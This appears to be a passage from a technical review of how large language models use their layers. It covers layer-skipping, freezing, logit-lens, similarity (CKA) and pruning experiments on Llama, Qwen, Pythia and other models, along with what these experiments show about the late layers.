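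The test has two versions, which lead to different conclusions about the late layers. In the first, the researchers skip a layer at every position and measure the effect at every position. The layer can then affect the prediction at its own position directly, since what it writes to the stream can reach the output through only the final normalisation and the unembedding. In the second, they skip the layer at a chosen position and all earlier ones, and measure the effect only at later positions. The layer can then matter only if attention in a higher layer carries what it wrote to those positions, so this version tests whether later computations use the layer's result.

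Layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B have a large effect on predictions when all positions, including the current one, are counted. They have very little effect on future positions, measured by either the later layers' updates or the output probabilities. First-half layers have clear effects on both. The researchers concluded that late layers work mostly independently of one another and adjust the next-token prediction, while the first half builds the information that other positions use.

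The architecture accounts for part of this contrast. Only the layers above layer s can read what it wrote at an earlier position, so a gradual decline towards the top is unavoidable, and the last layer cannot influence other positions within a fixed text. (When the model generates text, late layers influence everything that follows through the chosen token, which becomes the next input, but the test leaves this out.) The steep fall just above the middle is learned, because a layer there still has nearly 40 layers above it that could use its output.

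Meta's instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, gives nearly the same result. All layers affect future predictions slightly more, but the contrast between the two halves of the network remains. Qwen 3 32B again behaves differently. Its early layers hardly build on one another's results from earlier positions. They accumulate information in the residual stream until about layer 40, and a single layer then moves most of it to later positions.

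In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested how much higher layers depend on the residual stream at other positions. They used four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and altered the stream at every position except the current one. In one experiment they froze those positions at some layer k, so that all higher layers received the states from layer k. When the task was to name a country's capital, freezing them through the top half of the layers left accuracy about the same. They also replaced the states for "Italy" with those for "France" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?". This swap changed the answer to "Paris" when made in the lower layers, but the models still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third, because the current position had already taken in the information it needed.

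Arithmetic tests can separate whether the upper layers read earlier positions from whether they need the latest updates to them, which the capitals test cannot. On sums such as 1 + 2 + 3, the maths model Llemma also tolerated freezing the earlier positions from layer 16 on. Replacing those positions with random vectors preserved accuracy only in the top 10 percent of layers, and removing attention from the upper layers reduced it to chance. The upper layers were evidently still reading the earlier positions, but their mid-stack versions were good enough. This fits the result for Llama 3.1 70B, where late updates at earlier positions do not matter. The freezing result is less general on longer texts. On SQuAD, a test in which the model finds an answer in a paragraph, Mistral 7B matched its normal score only if freezing began at layer 30 of 32.

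Freezing the whole top half at once also avoids a problem with skipping one layer at a time, because the effects of single layers do not sum to their joint effect. *Accordion* (2026) measured this in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second-pass updates of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time increased prediction error by a total of 24.65 millinats per token (a millinat is a thousandth of the standard unit of this error). Removing all three together increased it by only 8.07, so the single tests overstated the joint effect in that model. Single tests can also understate the joint effect if two layers supply the same information. Small individual effects in the second half of Llama therefore do not show how much the error would rise without all 40 layers, even though, as Gahtan and colleagues recount, other researchers have permanently deleted up to half of a model's layers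 with only a small loss in prediction quality.

### What the late layers do to the prediction

If late layers mainly serve the current prediction, the logit lens should show that prediction taking shape in the second half of the stack. Csordás and colleagues applied the lens after each layer and compared the result with the model's final output. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another, and counted the tokens that the two top-five lists share. The lens starts to give meaningful predictions around the middle of the stack, and the probabilities move towards their final values over the remaining layers. They describe this as refinement, in which the broad content of the prediction is already in place and the later layers settle how much probability each candidate gets.

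The lens misses what layers add in directions that the unembedding ignores, but other experiments suggest the same conclusion. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters on short family stories. The stories end mid-sentence, for example with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the next token must be a word like "daughter". In all the models, the lens assigned high probability to family words from about two thirds of the way through the layers.

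In almost all models, the last layers then took some probability away from the family words and spread it over other tokens. Curth and colleagues suggest that this may improve calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often each token really comes next. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the lens gave the right answer for up to 50 percent of the longest stories at intermediate layers, but for only 10 percent at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line for the reader to fill in. The researchers think the prompt format was partly to blame, because developers had trained the model on a different one. Still, "refining" a prediction means moving it closer to the text that the model's training makes likely, which can be further from the right answer.

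### Harder questions and deeper layers

If a model solves a problem by building one result on another, a problem with more steps should occupy more layers. Csordás and colleagues first looked for this in single examples. They erased the residual stream at one position from a chosen layer onward and measured how much the final answer changed, to find how far up the layers the model still needed information from that position. A model that adds several numbers from left to right must add the first two before it can use the third, so it should need the later numbers until a higher layer. Llama 3.1 70B did not show this pattern. In both an arithmetic question and a two-step factual question, erasure had minimal effect anywhere in the second half of the layers, and later steps did not use more depth. The Qwen 3 models used more layers than Llama, but that number also did not depend on the number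 of steps.

To check this over more examples, the team defined a depth score. Let e(l) be the importance of layer l, measured by its effect on future positions in the skipping test. The score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = [1·e(1) + 2·e(2) + … + L·e(L)] / [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L)]

The score d is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer matters. In an 80-layer model whose layers all matter equally, d is 40.5. If each layer in the upper half matters a fifth as much as each layer in the lower half, d falls to about 27. If a model relied more on later layers to solve harder problems, d would rise with difficulty.

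The problems came from two datasets. MATH contains competition problems in five difficulty levels, and MQuAKE contains factual questions that require the model to chain several facts, or hops. For example, "What is the capital of the country where this author was born?" has two hops. With 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops, the depth score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased, both for effects on later layers and for effects on predictions. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models. The team calls the complete lack of evidence for dynamic computation surprising.

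This test may not have been able to detect a modest effect. Worked solutions to MATH problems include their intermediate steps, so a harder problem may require more tokens instead of more layers per token. Most tokens in these solutions are also easy to predict, so averaging over sampled positions mixes the few demanding predictions with many easy ones. If a model needed two or three extra layers for each extra hop, an average over 80 layers would move only slightly, which would be hard to see with 20 examples.

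Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to remove these problems. Solving each story takes a chain of 2 to 10 relations, so the length of the chain gives an exact measure of difficulty. The answer is always a single token, so the model must work it out in one pass through its layers. They generated 100 test stories for each chain length. In the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of chain length. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and two 7B Qwen models, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

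They also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then copied single vectors from the original run into the altered run to see which restored the original answer. This shows where information about that word sits at each layer. In longer stories, the information generally moved to other positions at earlier layers, which leaves more layers to combine it. These tests used at most 30 stories per setting. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, the information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final position earlier.

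Curth and colleagues call the evidence in pretrained models limited. It contradicts the claim that models show no sign of adapting their depth, and it appears in larger models, including a Llama 3.1 model from the original study. But a shift of several layers is small compared with the 16 layers in the upper half of that model, and the experiments did not include the 70B model.

### Stretching 28 layers over 48

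Csordás and colleagues also compared a deep model with a shallow one, which none of the tests above does. They used two Qwen 2.5 models with the same tokenizer, the 1.5B version with 28 layers and the 14B version with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map (a matrix) to predict the deep model's residual stream from the shallow model's. Training all 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps took 80 GPU-days. They scored each map by its relative error, the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true vector.

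The prediction errors showed a clear diagonal of best matches between layers at equal relative depth, where layer 12 of 48 in the 14B model corresponds to layer 7 of 28 in the 1.5B model, and layer 24 to layer 14. This suggests that the 14B model does the same things as the 1.5B model in smaller steps. If it instead did roughly the smaller model's work in its first 28 layers and then continued with computations that the smaller model has no room for, its top 20 layers would be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

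Agreement at the two ends of the diagonal is unavoidable, because both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next token. Agreement in the middle is more informative, because nothing in the architecture requires the models' intermediate computations to resemble each other. The test covers only one pair of models, however, and the team says researchers should repeat it on deeper ones.

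Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open models from five developers, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B. They fed 2,048 web texts to each model and, for every text and layer, listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors at that layer. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B agreed on seven of the ten. Two random lists would share about 0.05 texts on average. Overall, layers at the same relative depth agreed most, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

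The same study found that the lists of neighbours change from layer to layer within a model. For the ice-climbing text, layers 10 and 30 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B had no neighbours in common, so the layers between them do much more than slightly refine the vectors. Deeper models spread this sequence of changes over more layers.

Neither method is good at detecting small additions. A linear map with a relative error of 10 percent captures 99 percent of the vector's squared length, but a rare new feature could lie entirely in the missing 1 percent. The evidence supports the claim that the computation follows the same broad course in shallow and deep models, but it is weaker evidence on whether the deep model also computes some things that the shallow one cannot.

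### Is the second half wasted?

Csordás and colleagues argue that models use half of their capacity to match the exact probability distribution, although only the few most likely tokens matter in practice. They would prefer those layers to combine information into more complex results. They also point out that if the late layers do not build on one another, all the information they need must be in the stream at the same time, so the stream's width may become a bottleneck.

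The skipping and freezing experiments are good evidence that, in the models tested, late layers do little that later positions build on. Whether this is an inefficient use of layers depends on what one wants from the model. Pretraining rewards a model for the probability it gives to the actual next token at every position, so adjusting those probabilities directly serves the training objective. The skipping test shows that current predictions change a lot without the late layers.

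How much these adjustments matter depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared different ways of scoring a model after removing layers.

That study found that the deeper layers look dispensable when the test only checks which of several given answers the model rates most likely, but are necessary when the model has to write out its reasoning. Small errors in the probabilities do little harm to a single choice between fixed answers, but they can accumulate over hundreds of generated tokens.

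Deeper models also perform better. Csordás and colleagues fitted a regression to 132 base models on a public leaderboard, predicting score from depth, width and feed-forward size, and depth was highly significant. But developers tend to give deeper models more training data and computing power, so the regression cannot show how much of the gain comes from depth itself.

The small sample limits all of these conclusions. Ten word problems of one type are enough to show a large, regular difference between two halves of a stack, especially when it recurs in models of three sizes, but they can't show that late layers never pass on useful results, because only certain questions might require this. In two-step factual questions, for example, a model may need one layer to recall the first fact and a higher one to use it. The team describes the work as a case study of several Llama and Qwen models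 and warns that other models may differ, as Qwen 3 32B already does.

Training seems to explain part of the pattern. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic, both standard transformers and MoEUT models, which reuse the same layers several times. They then erased parts of the stream in four examples and inspected the results by hand. Standard transformers trained to predict both the question and the answer left their second half largely unused, as Llama does. Those trained to predict only the answer used more of their layers. The MoEUT models used more layers in both cases, perhaps because reusing weights makes what an early layer learns available in later layers.

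Using more layers did not always improve accuracy. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT scored 36 percent and the standard transformer 41 percent when both learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. When they learned to predict only the answers, MoEUT scored 63 percent and the standard transformer 48 percent.

Further training has mixed effects on how existing models use their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, and its late layers gained influence only over the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues found a larger change when they retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on family stories. The models then reached the right answer at higher layers for longer chains of family relations, but they lost their general language ability and did worse on chains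 longer than those in training. Modelling ordinary text may therefore occupy layers that a specialised model could use for reasoning.

Developers may also be able to change the pattern during pretraining. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* examines models that start shallow and gain layers in the middle of the stack during training. These models use their depth more effectively than models whose number of layers is fixed from the start, and earlier work found that they also reason better.

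## Sixteen models compared: does a low effective depth mean idle layers?

In Llama 3.1 70B, the lower half of the layers computes most of the results that other positions use. A larger model, or one trained to reason at length, might keep computing them up to a higher layer. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for such differences in twelve models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The models come in four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version that DeepSeek trained further on long written-out reasoning.

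### The turning point in Qwen 2.5

Hu and colleagues defined a model's effective depth as the position of the layer where it switches from building up information to refining its prediction. One of their measures is the layer where the cosine between the updates and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. The other two use the logit lens. One is the layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3.

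The table gives each turning point as a share of the model's layers. The figures are for the base models on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible ending for a short passage.

| Model | Layers | Cosine changes sign | Divergence halves | Top-five lists overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
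| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

By the cosine measure, the turning point stays at roughly 60 to 70 percent of the depth, so the number of layers above it grows from 11 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers and have more ineffective ones.

This conclusion depends on the measure. In the 32B model, the turning point is at 69 percent of the depth by the cosine and at 97 percent by the top-five lists. Both lens measures also rise with model size, which the researchers call a mild trend. They acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable. In DeepSeek's reasoning version of the 1.5B model, for example, the divergence halved at layer 1 on grade-school maths but at layer 24 on competition maths. The two smallest sizes both have 28 layers, so the study covers only three depths.

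Further training on long reasoning did not move the turning point upward. On grade-school maths, the cosine changed sign at layer 30 in both the base and reasoning versions of the 14B model. In the 32B model, it changed sign at layer 46 in the base version and layer 42 in the reasoning version. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they write out more steps rather than because they compute more deeply for each token. Harder tasks also made little difference. In the 32B base model, the cosine changed sign at layer 43 on HellaSwag and at layer 46 on both kinds of maths problem.

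Curth and colleagues, who did find some adaptation to difficulty in their tests with family stories, suspect that these comparisons were too coarse to detect it. Each score averages over all the tokens of an answer, and the three tasks differ in much more than difficulty. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found differences between tokens that such an average would hide. They applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Punctuation and words like "the" became the predicted token at lower layers than nouns and verbs did. In multi-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest.

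Gupta and colleagues also tested this by taking the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a review was positive or negative, and copying it into the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at a low layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but at a high layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The model had evidently determined the set of possible answers partway up the stack, and the lens readings suggest that it chose among them in the layers above.

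### Comparing layers by how they arrange texts

Gahtan and colleagues use the term effective depth in another sense, to mean how much the residual stream states differ from layer to layer. They measured this in sixteen open models with 6 to 64 layers. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and, at every layer, averaged the stream over each passage's tokens to get one vector per passage.

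The study compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). At each layer, CKA subtracts the average vector from all 10,000 vectors, then takes the dot product of every pair of passages' vectors. These dot products show which passages have similar vectors at that layer. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two layers' lists of dot products. It is 1 if both layers arrange the passages the same way, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. Rotating all the vectors at one layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change it.

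Let ρ(k) be the average CKA between layers that are k apart. For a model with L layers,

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/L)·ρ(1) + (1 − 2/L)·ρ(2) + … + (1/L)·ρ(L−1)])

D_eff equals L if all layers are unrelated (every ρ(k) is 0) and 1 if they are all identical by this measure (every ρ(k) is 1). The formula weights each distance k in proportion to the number of layer pairs that far apart, L − k, so it simplifies to 1 divided by the average CKA over the whole L × L table of layer pairs, including each layer with itself. For example, a D_eff of 1.25 means an average CKA of 0.8.

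### Why distinct updates still score below 2

Suppose we ignore the embedding and every layer writes an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others. The state after layer 20 then consists of 20 updates, including the ten that make up the state after layer 10. The CKA between these two states is 10/20, and in general it is i/j for layers i < j.

The similarities of layer j to all the layers below it add up to

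1/j + 2/j + … + (j−1)/j = (j−1)/2

Summing this over all layers, counting each pair twice and adding the L ones for each layer with itself gives a table total of L(L+1)/2. D_eff is L² divided by that total:

D_eff = 2L / (L+1)

For 32 layers the total is 528, so D_eff is 1,024/528, or about 1.94. For 64 layers it is 4,096/2,080, or about 1.97. Doubling the depth barely changes the score, which can never reach 2. As a share of the layers, the score falls from 6.1 to 3.1 percent. Every layer in this construction writes something new, so it would be wrong to read 3.1 percent as the share of layers in use and conclude that 62 of the 64 are idle.

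The low score comes from adding the updates together. The measure can detect distinct states. When Gahtan and colleagues constructed 32 unrelated states, with nothing carried over from one layer to the next, they obtained a D_eff of almost 32.

### Fifteen models below the reference

The table compares real models with a reference value of 2L/(L+1). The gap is the percentage by which a model falls below that value. The last column repeats the measurement with every token's vector rescaled to the same length, so that a few very long vectors cannot dominate a passage's average.

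| Models | Layers | D_eff | Gap | Gap with rescaled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (5 models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% | 30–42% |
| OLMo 2 (3 models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% | 40–41% |
| Qwen 3.5 (5 models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% | 43–45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% | 34% |

Fifteen of the sixteen models have a D_eff below the reference, and models in the same family tend to have similar gaps. D_eff cannot fall below 1, so the largest possible gap for a 32-layer model is about 48 percent. The Qwen 3.5 models with 24 or 32 layers are close to that limit.

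These scores do not measure how many layers a model needs. If they did, researchers could delete about 30 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but pruning studies report removing at most about half of a model's layers. Within Qwen 3.5, the models with the lowest D_eff per layer also score highest on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. If a low D_eff meant idle layers, we would expect the opposite, but this is weak evidence because the five models also differ in size and depth.

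To explain the gap, Gahtan and colleagues made the reference more realistic in steps. They first replaced the equal update sizes with those measured in each model, but all sixteen models still fell below the reference. Adding the embedding did not close the gap either. When they also included the measured similarity between different layers' updates, the reference dropped below the real score in every model. Most of the gap therefore comes from similarity between updates. The real states are more varied than this reference predicts, so the similarity does not make the layers copies of each other.

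### What similar updates have in common

Two layers' updates can be similar by CKA and still point in unrelated directions. Suppose layer 10 adds one vector to every passage about cooking, and layer 11 adds a perpendicular vector to the same passages. Both updates separate cooking from everything else, so their CKA is 1, but their cosine similarity is 0. Later layers can read the two vectors separately, and layer 11 may carry out a different step of the same task.

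Measurements of the updates' directions fit this possibility. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between neighbouring updates for individual tokens, mainly in Pythia models. The angles were large, so the updates were only weakly correlated. Gahtan and colleagues, by contrast, found an average CKA of 0.60 to 0.85 between neighbouring updates in six models. Part of the difference may also come from averaging over passages, which keeps the general topic and loses much of what is specific to each token.

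Similar layers can also improve a model. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to about 200 training results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, with separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data. The part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They think many layers make similar, imperfect corrections whose errors partly cancel, as when several estimates are averaged. They consider this an inefficient use of depth, since layers that built on one another might reduce the error faster. The fitted exponent for depth is uncertain, at 1.2 ± 0.3, and the fit assumes that the effects of width and depth add up.

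### The first token's very large values

Gemma 3 12B appears to be an exception because of a few extremely large numbers at the first token of each text, which is often a fixed start marker. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that this token's vector typically grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. In Pythia 410M this happens at layer 5 for every text, and the pattern appears after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), the extreme values then stay almost constant through the rest of the network and hardly depend on the text. The paper also reports that setting even the largest few to zero makes the model collapse.

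Once the first token's vector is this long, many heads put most of their attention weight on that token. The values they read there are close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing to the current position. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the start marker. The marker's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and the share of heads that focused on the marker fell from at least 85 percent to zero.

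Such a vector can distort any measure that averages over tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B it is up to 310 times as long as the other tokens' vectors, and the passages contain at most 512 tokens. Gahtan and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after rescaling the tokens, using only the second token of each passage, or removing the one or three directions along which the passages varied most. Gemma 3 12B fell below the reference every time, by 27 to 42 percent. After rescaling, all sixteen models were below it.

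Rescaling also shrinks most of the differences between families. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which had gaps of 21 to 24 percent, rise to the level of OLMo 2. The original family differences therefore partly reflect how each model handles its first token. But the results also depend on the choice of correction. Using only the second token cuts the gap of Qwen 3.5 9B from 41 to 16 percent and puts the smallest Pythia model slightly above the reference.

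### The pattern before and during training

If low scores reflected layers that had failed to learn anything useful, the scores should depend on training. In OLMo 2 1B, the gap was already about 40 percent at the first available checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. In the 13B version, it stayed between 40 and 43 percent from random initial weights to 5 trillion tokens. In Pythia 1.4B, however, the gap shrank from 44 percent after 2 billion tokens to 26 percent after 300 billion.

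Models with random weights have almost the same D_eff as trained ones. OLMo 2 7B has a D_eff of 0.037 per layer when trained and 0.036 with random weights, and the largest difference in any of the nine models compared was 0.018. A layer with random weights still turns similar inputs into similar outputs, so the pattern of similarity among passages is probably much the same in its update as in the residual stream. We can therefore learn little from D_eff about what the layers compute.

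Gahtan and colleagues also tried to make the states more distinct, and so raise the score, by weakening the residual stream. They trained small 12-layer models on Shakespeare's text, multiplying the stream by a constant before adding each update. A factor of 0.75 left the score unchanged. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 raised it from 0.094 per layer to 0.124 and 0.268, but those models learned little more than how often each character occurs.

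### Which findings about Llama 3.1 70B still hold

Gahtan and colleagues did not include Llama 3.1 70B, but their objection applies to every finding based on the similarity of accumulated states. The linear maps that Csordás and colleagues trained between two Qwen models compare such states, so distinct late updates could go undetected. In Llama 3.1 70B, accumulation partly explains why late updates are relatively small, but not why the relative size of updates drops suddenly near the middle.

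The change of sign in the cosine between updates and stream is harder to dismiss, because unrelated updates would give a cosine near zero. But it does not show whether later layers use what the upper layers write, and neither do the turning points that Hu and colleagues derived from this cosine.

The causal tests do not depend on how similar the states are, so the objection does not affect them. In one test, skipping an upper layer of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions hardly changes what the model computes at later ones. Other tests erased or froze the residual stream from a given layer onward.

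Accumulation may still contribute to these results. If a layer's update is a tenth as long as the stream, removing it barely changes the stream's direction, so the layers above receive almost the same input. The same content in a longer update could have had a larger effect. A weak causal effect shows that the trained model makes little use of a layer, but not whether the layer computed little of use or its update was too short relative to the stream.

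*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined similarity measures with causal tests in models that the researchers trained themselves, each with 400 million parameters. In a standard pre-norm model with 32 layers, the states became increasingly similar with depth, and the upper layers depended only weakly on one another. When the researchers skipped layers above the bottom quarter of the stack, one at a time, a later layer's update changed by more than 45 percent of its length in only about 1 percent of layer pairs. In a 32-layer model whose layers choose among earlier outputs, the states differed more and the figure rose to about 16 percent. The dependence between upper layers therefore varies with how the layers share the residual stream, even at the same depth.

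## Removing, swapping and repeating layers in trained models

Skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B shows which later computations depend on it. A cruder experiment is to delete, reorder or repeat a trained model's layers and then run ordinary tests on it. Many models keep most of their performance on these tests after large edits, and some researchers took this as evidence that many layers are unnecessary. That conclusion depends on which test they used and on whether other layers made up for the missing ones.

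### Why an edited stack still runs

Let f and g be the updates that two neighbouring layers compute from whatever stream they receive. A stream h normally leaves the pair as

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

If two consecutive layers compute f and then g, and h is the residual stream entering the first, deleting the lower layer gives h + g(h), and swapping the two gives h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)). In both cases, the input to every remaining layer still contains h. If each layer replaced the stream instead of adding to it, the normal result would be g(f(h)), and deleting the lower layer would give g an input unlike any it received in training.

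Deleting layer f removes its entire update f(h), along with any effect that update had on the output of the later layer g. Swapping f and g keeps both updates and changes only the parts that depend on the order. If the updates are small compared with the residual stream, those parts should usually be small too, so swaps should do less damage than deletions.

Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image networks with residual connections keep working when one layer is removed, while networks without them do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same test on a language model. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

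### Removing up to half of the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers, including Meta's Llama 2 family from 2023. For a chosen number n, they found the block of n consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least from input to output. They deleted that block, joined the layers on either side, and then "healed" the model by training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

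MMLU scores barely changed at first as layers were removed, then fell suddenly to 25 percent, the score for guessing among four answers. The fall came after removal of 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20 percent in the first Qwen models. Deleting layers from the second-to-last downwards, without measuring anything, worked almost as well after healing but poorly without it.

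*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer separately by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the stream entering the layer and the stream leaving it. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring layers, with no further training in the main experiments. The table gives four models' test scores before and after they removed about a quarter of each model's weights. XSum tests summary writing, and Baichuan 2 is a family of mainly Chinese-language models.

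| Model | Weights removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the pruned Llama 2 13B on MMLU, which is still a small loss.

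Both selection rules tend to pick late layers, partly because dilution makes any late update look small, even one with entirely new content. Men and colleagues derived the same effect for models with random weights and took it as a reason to expect redundant layers. Still, deleting a layer with a low score on their measure generally raised perplexity less than deleting one with a high score.

The last layer is an exception to the rule that late layers matter little. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all the damage came from losing its feed-forward sublayer, since removing only its attention sublayer raised perplexity to just 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that this last feed-forward sublayer is effectively part of the output step.

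### What multiple-choice scores miss

Removing layers can make a model much worse at predicting text without lowering its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. When Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4 percent, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8.

Mathematics scores also fell early in pruning. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning lowered Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, while its MMLU score stayed flat. Men and colleagues suspect that mathematics scores fall because errors accumulate over long answers. To test this kind of explanation, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned models write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Those scores also stayed flat as the first layers were removed, so the team concluded that deeper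 layers probably matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

The HellaSwag results support them to some extent, because the benchmark requires no long answer. But the test with written reasoning was weak, because even the complete Llama 2 70B scored only about 43 percent on it, against about 69 percent without written reasoning, and so had less performance to lose. The two studies also differ in healing, which may have repaired the kind of error that Men and colleagues had in mind.

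Retraining recovers only part of the performance lost when layers are removed. Men and colleagues replaced the removed layers of Llama 2 7B with small feed-forward modules and retrained the model. Its average score over 13 tests rose from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the original model, and its XSum score rose from 0.7 to 4.9.

### Which layers a model can spare

Newer models also tolerate some deletions, but experiments on them make it harder to identify which layers are spare. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tests every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3 8B on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The model tolerated deletions above layer 25, where the layers' states resemble one another.

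Which layers appear redundant also depends on the choice of text and goal. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the apparently redundant layers in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to identify them. If so, a layer that is redundant for one purpose may be necessary for another.

Which layers are expendable also depends on where the model normalises the stream. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, removed single layers from Llama 2 7B, a pre-norm model, and from BERT-large, an older Google model that normalises the stream after each addition (post-norm). The expendable layers were the late ones in Llama and the early ones in BERT. Removing layers 2 and 3 even improved BERT's score slightly.

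Those two models differ in many other ways, so Li and colleagues also trained a pair of 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. In the post-norm model, removing early layers did little harm, but layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first were expendable. They attributed this to the growth of the residual stream. Normalisation divides by the stream's size, so as the stream grows, the gradients that train the later layers shrink.

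Using post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 18.65 to 18.18. Li and colleagues call pre-norm the root cause of weak late layers. Their controlled comparison shows that pre-norm can weaken late layers in small models, but not how much of the weakness it explains in a 70B model.

### Swapping neighbours and four proposed stages

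Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. When the changed layers were away from the ends of the stack, 72 to 95 percent of top predictions stayed the same. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, as the equations above suggest. Deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged the models' predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in the Pythia models but not in GPT-2.

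From these results and further measurements, including some on Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed that a model works in four stages. The first, which they call detokenization, combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. In support of this, early attention heads attend mostly to the previous five tokens. In words made of four tokens, one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attends strongly from the last token to the first. The importance of the first layer is also consistent with detokenization, although in Pythia this layer partly acts as an extension of the embedding, because its feed-forward sublayer receives information only about the current token.

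The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up facts and meanings but does not yet settle on a next token. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction in these layers. Most of the other evidence comes from earlier studies. In one, simple classifiers reading the stream got steadily better at recovering places and dates from layer to layer. Other researchers located the recall of facts in feed-forward sublayers in this region.

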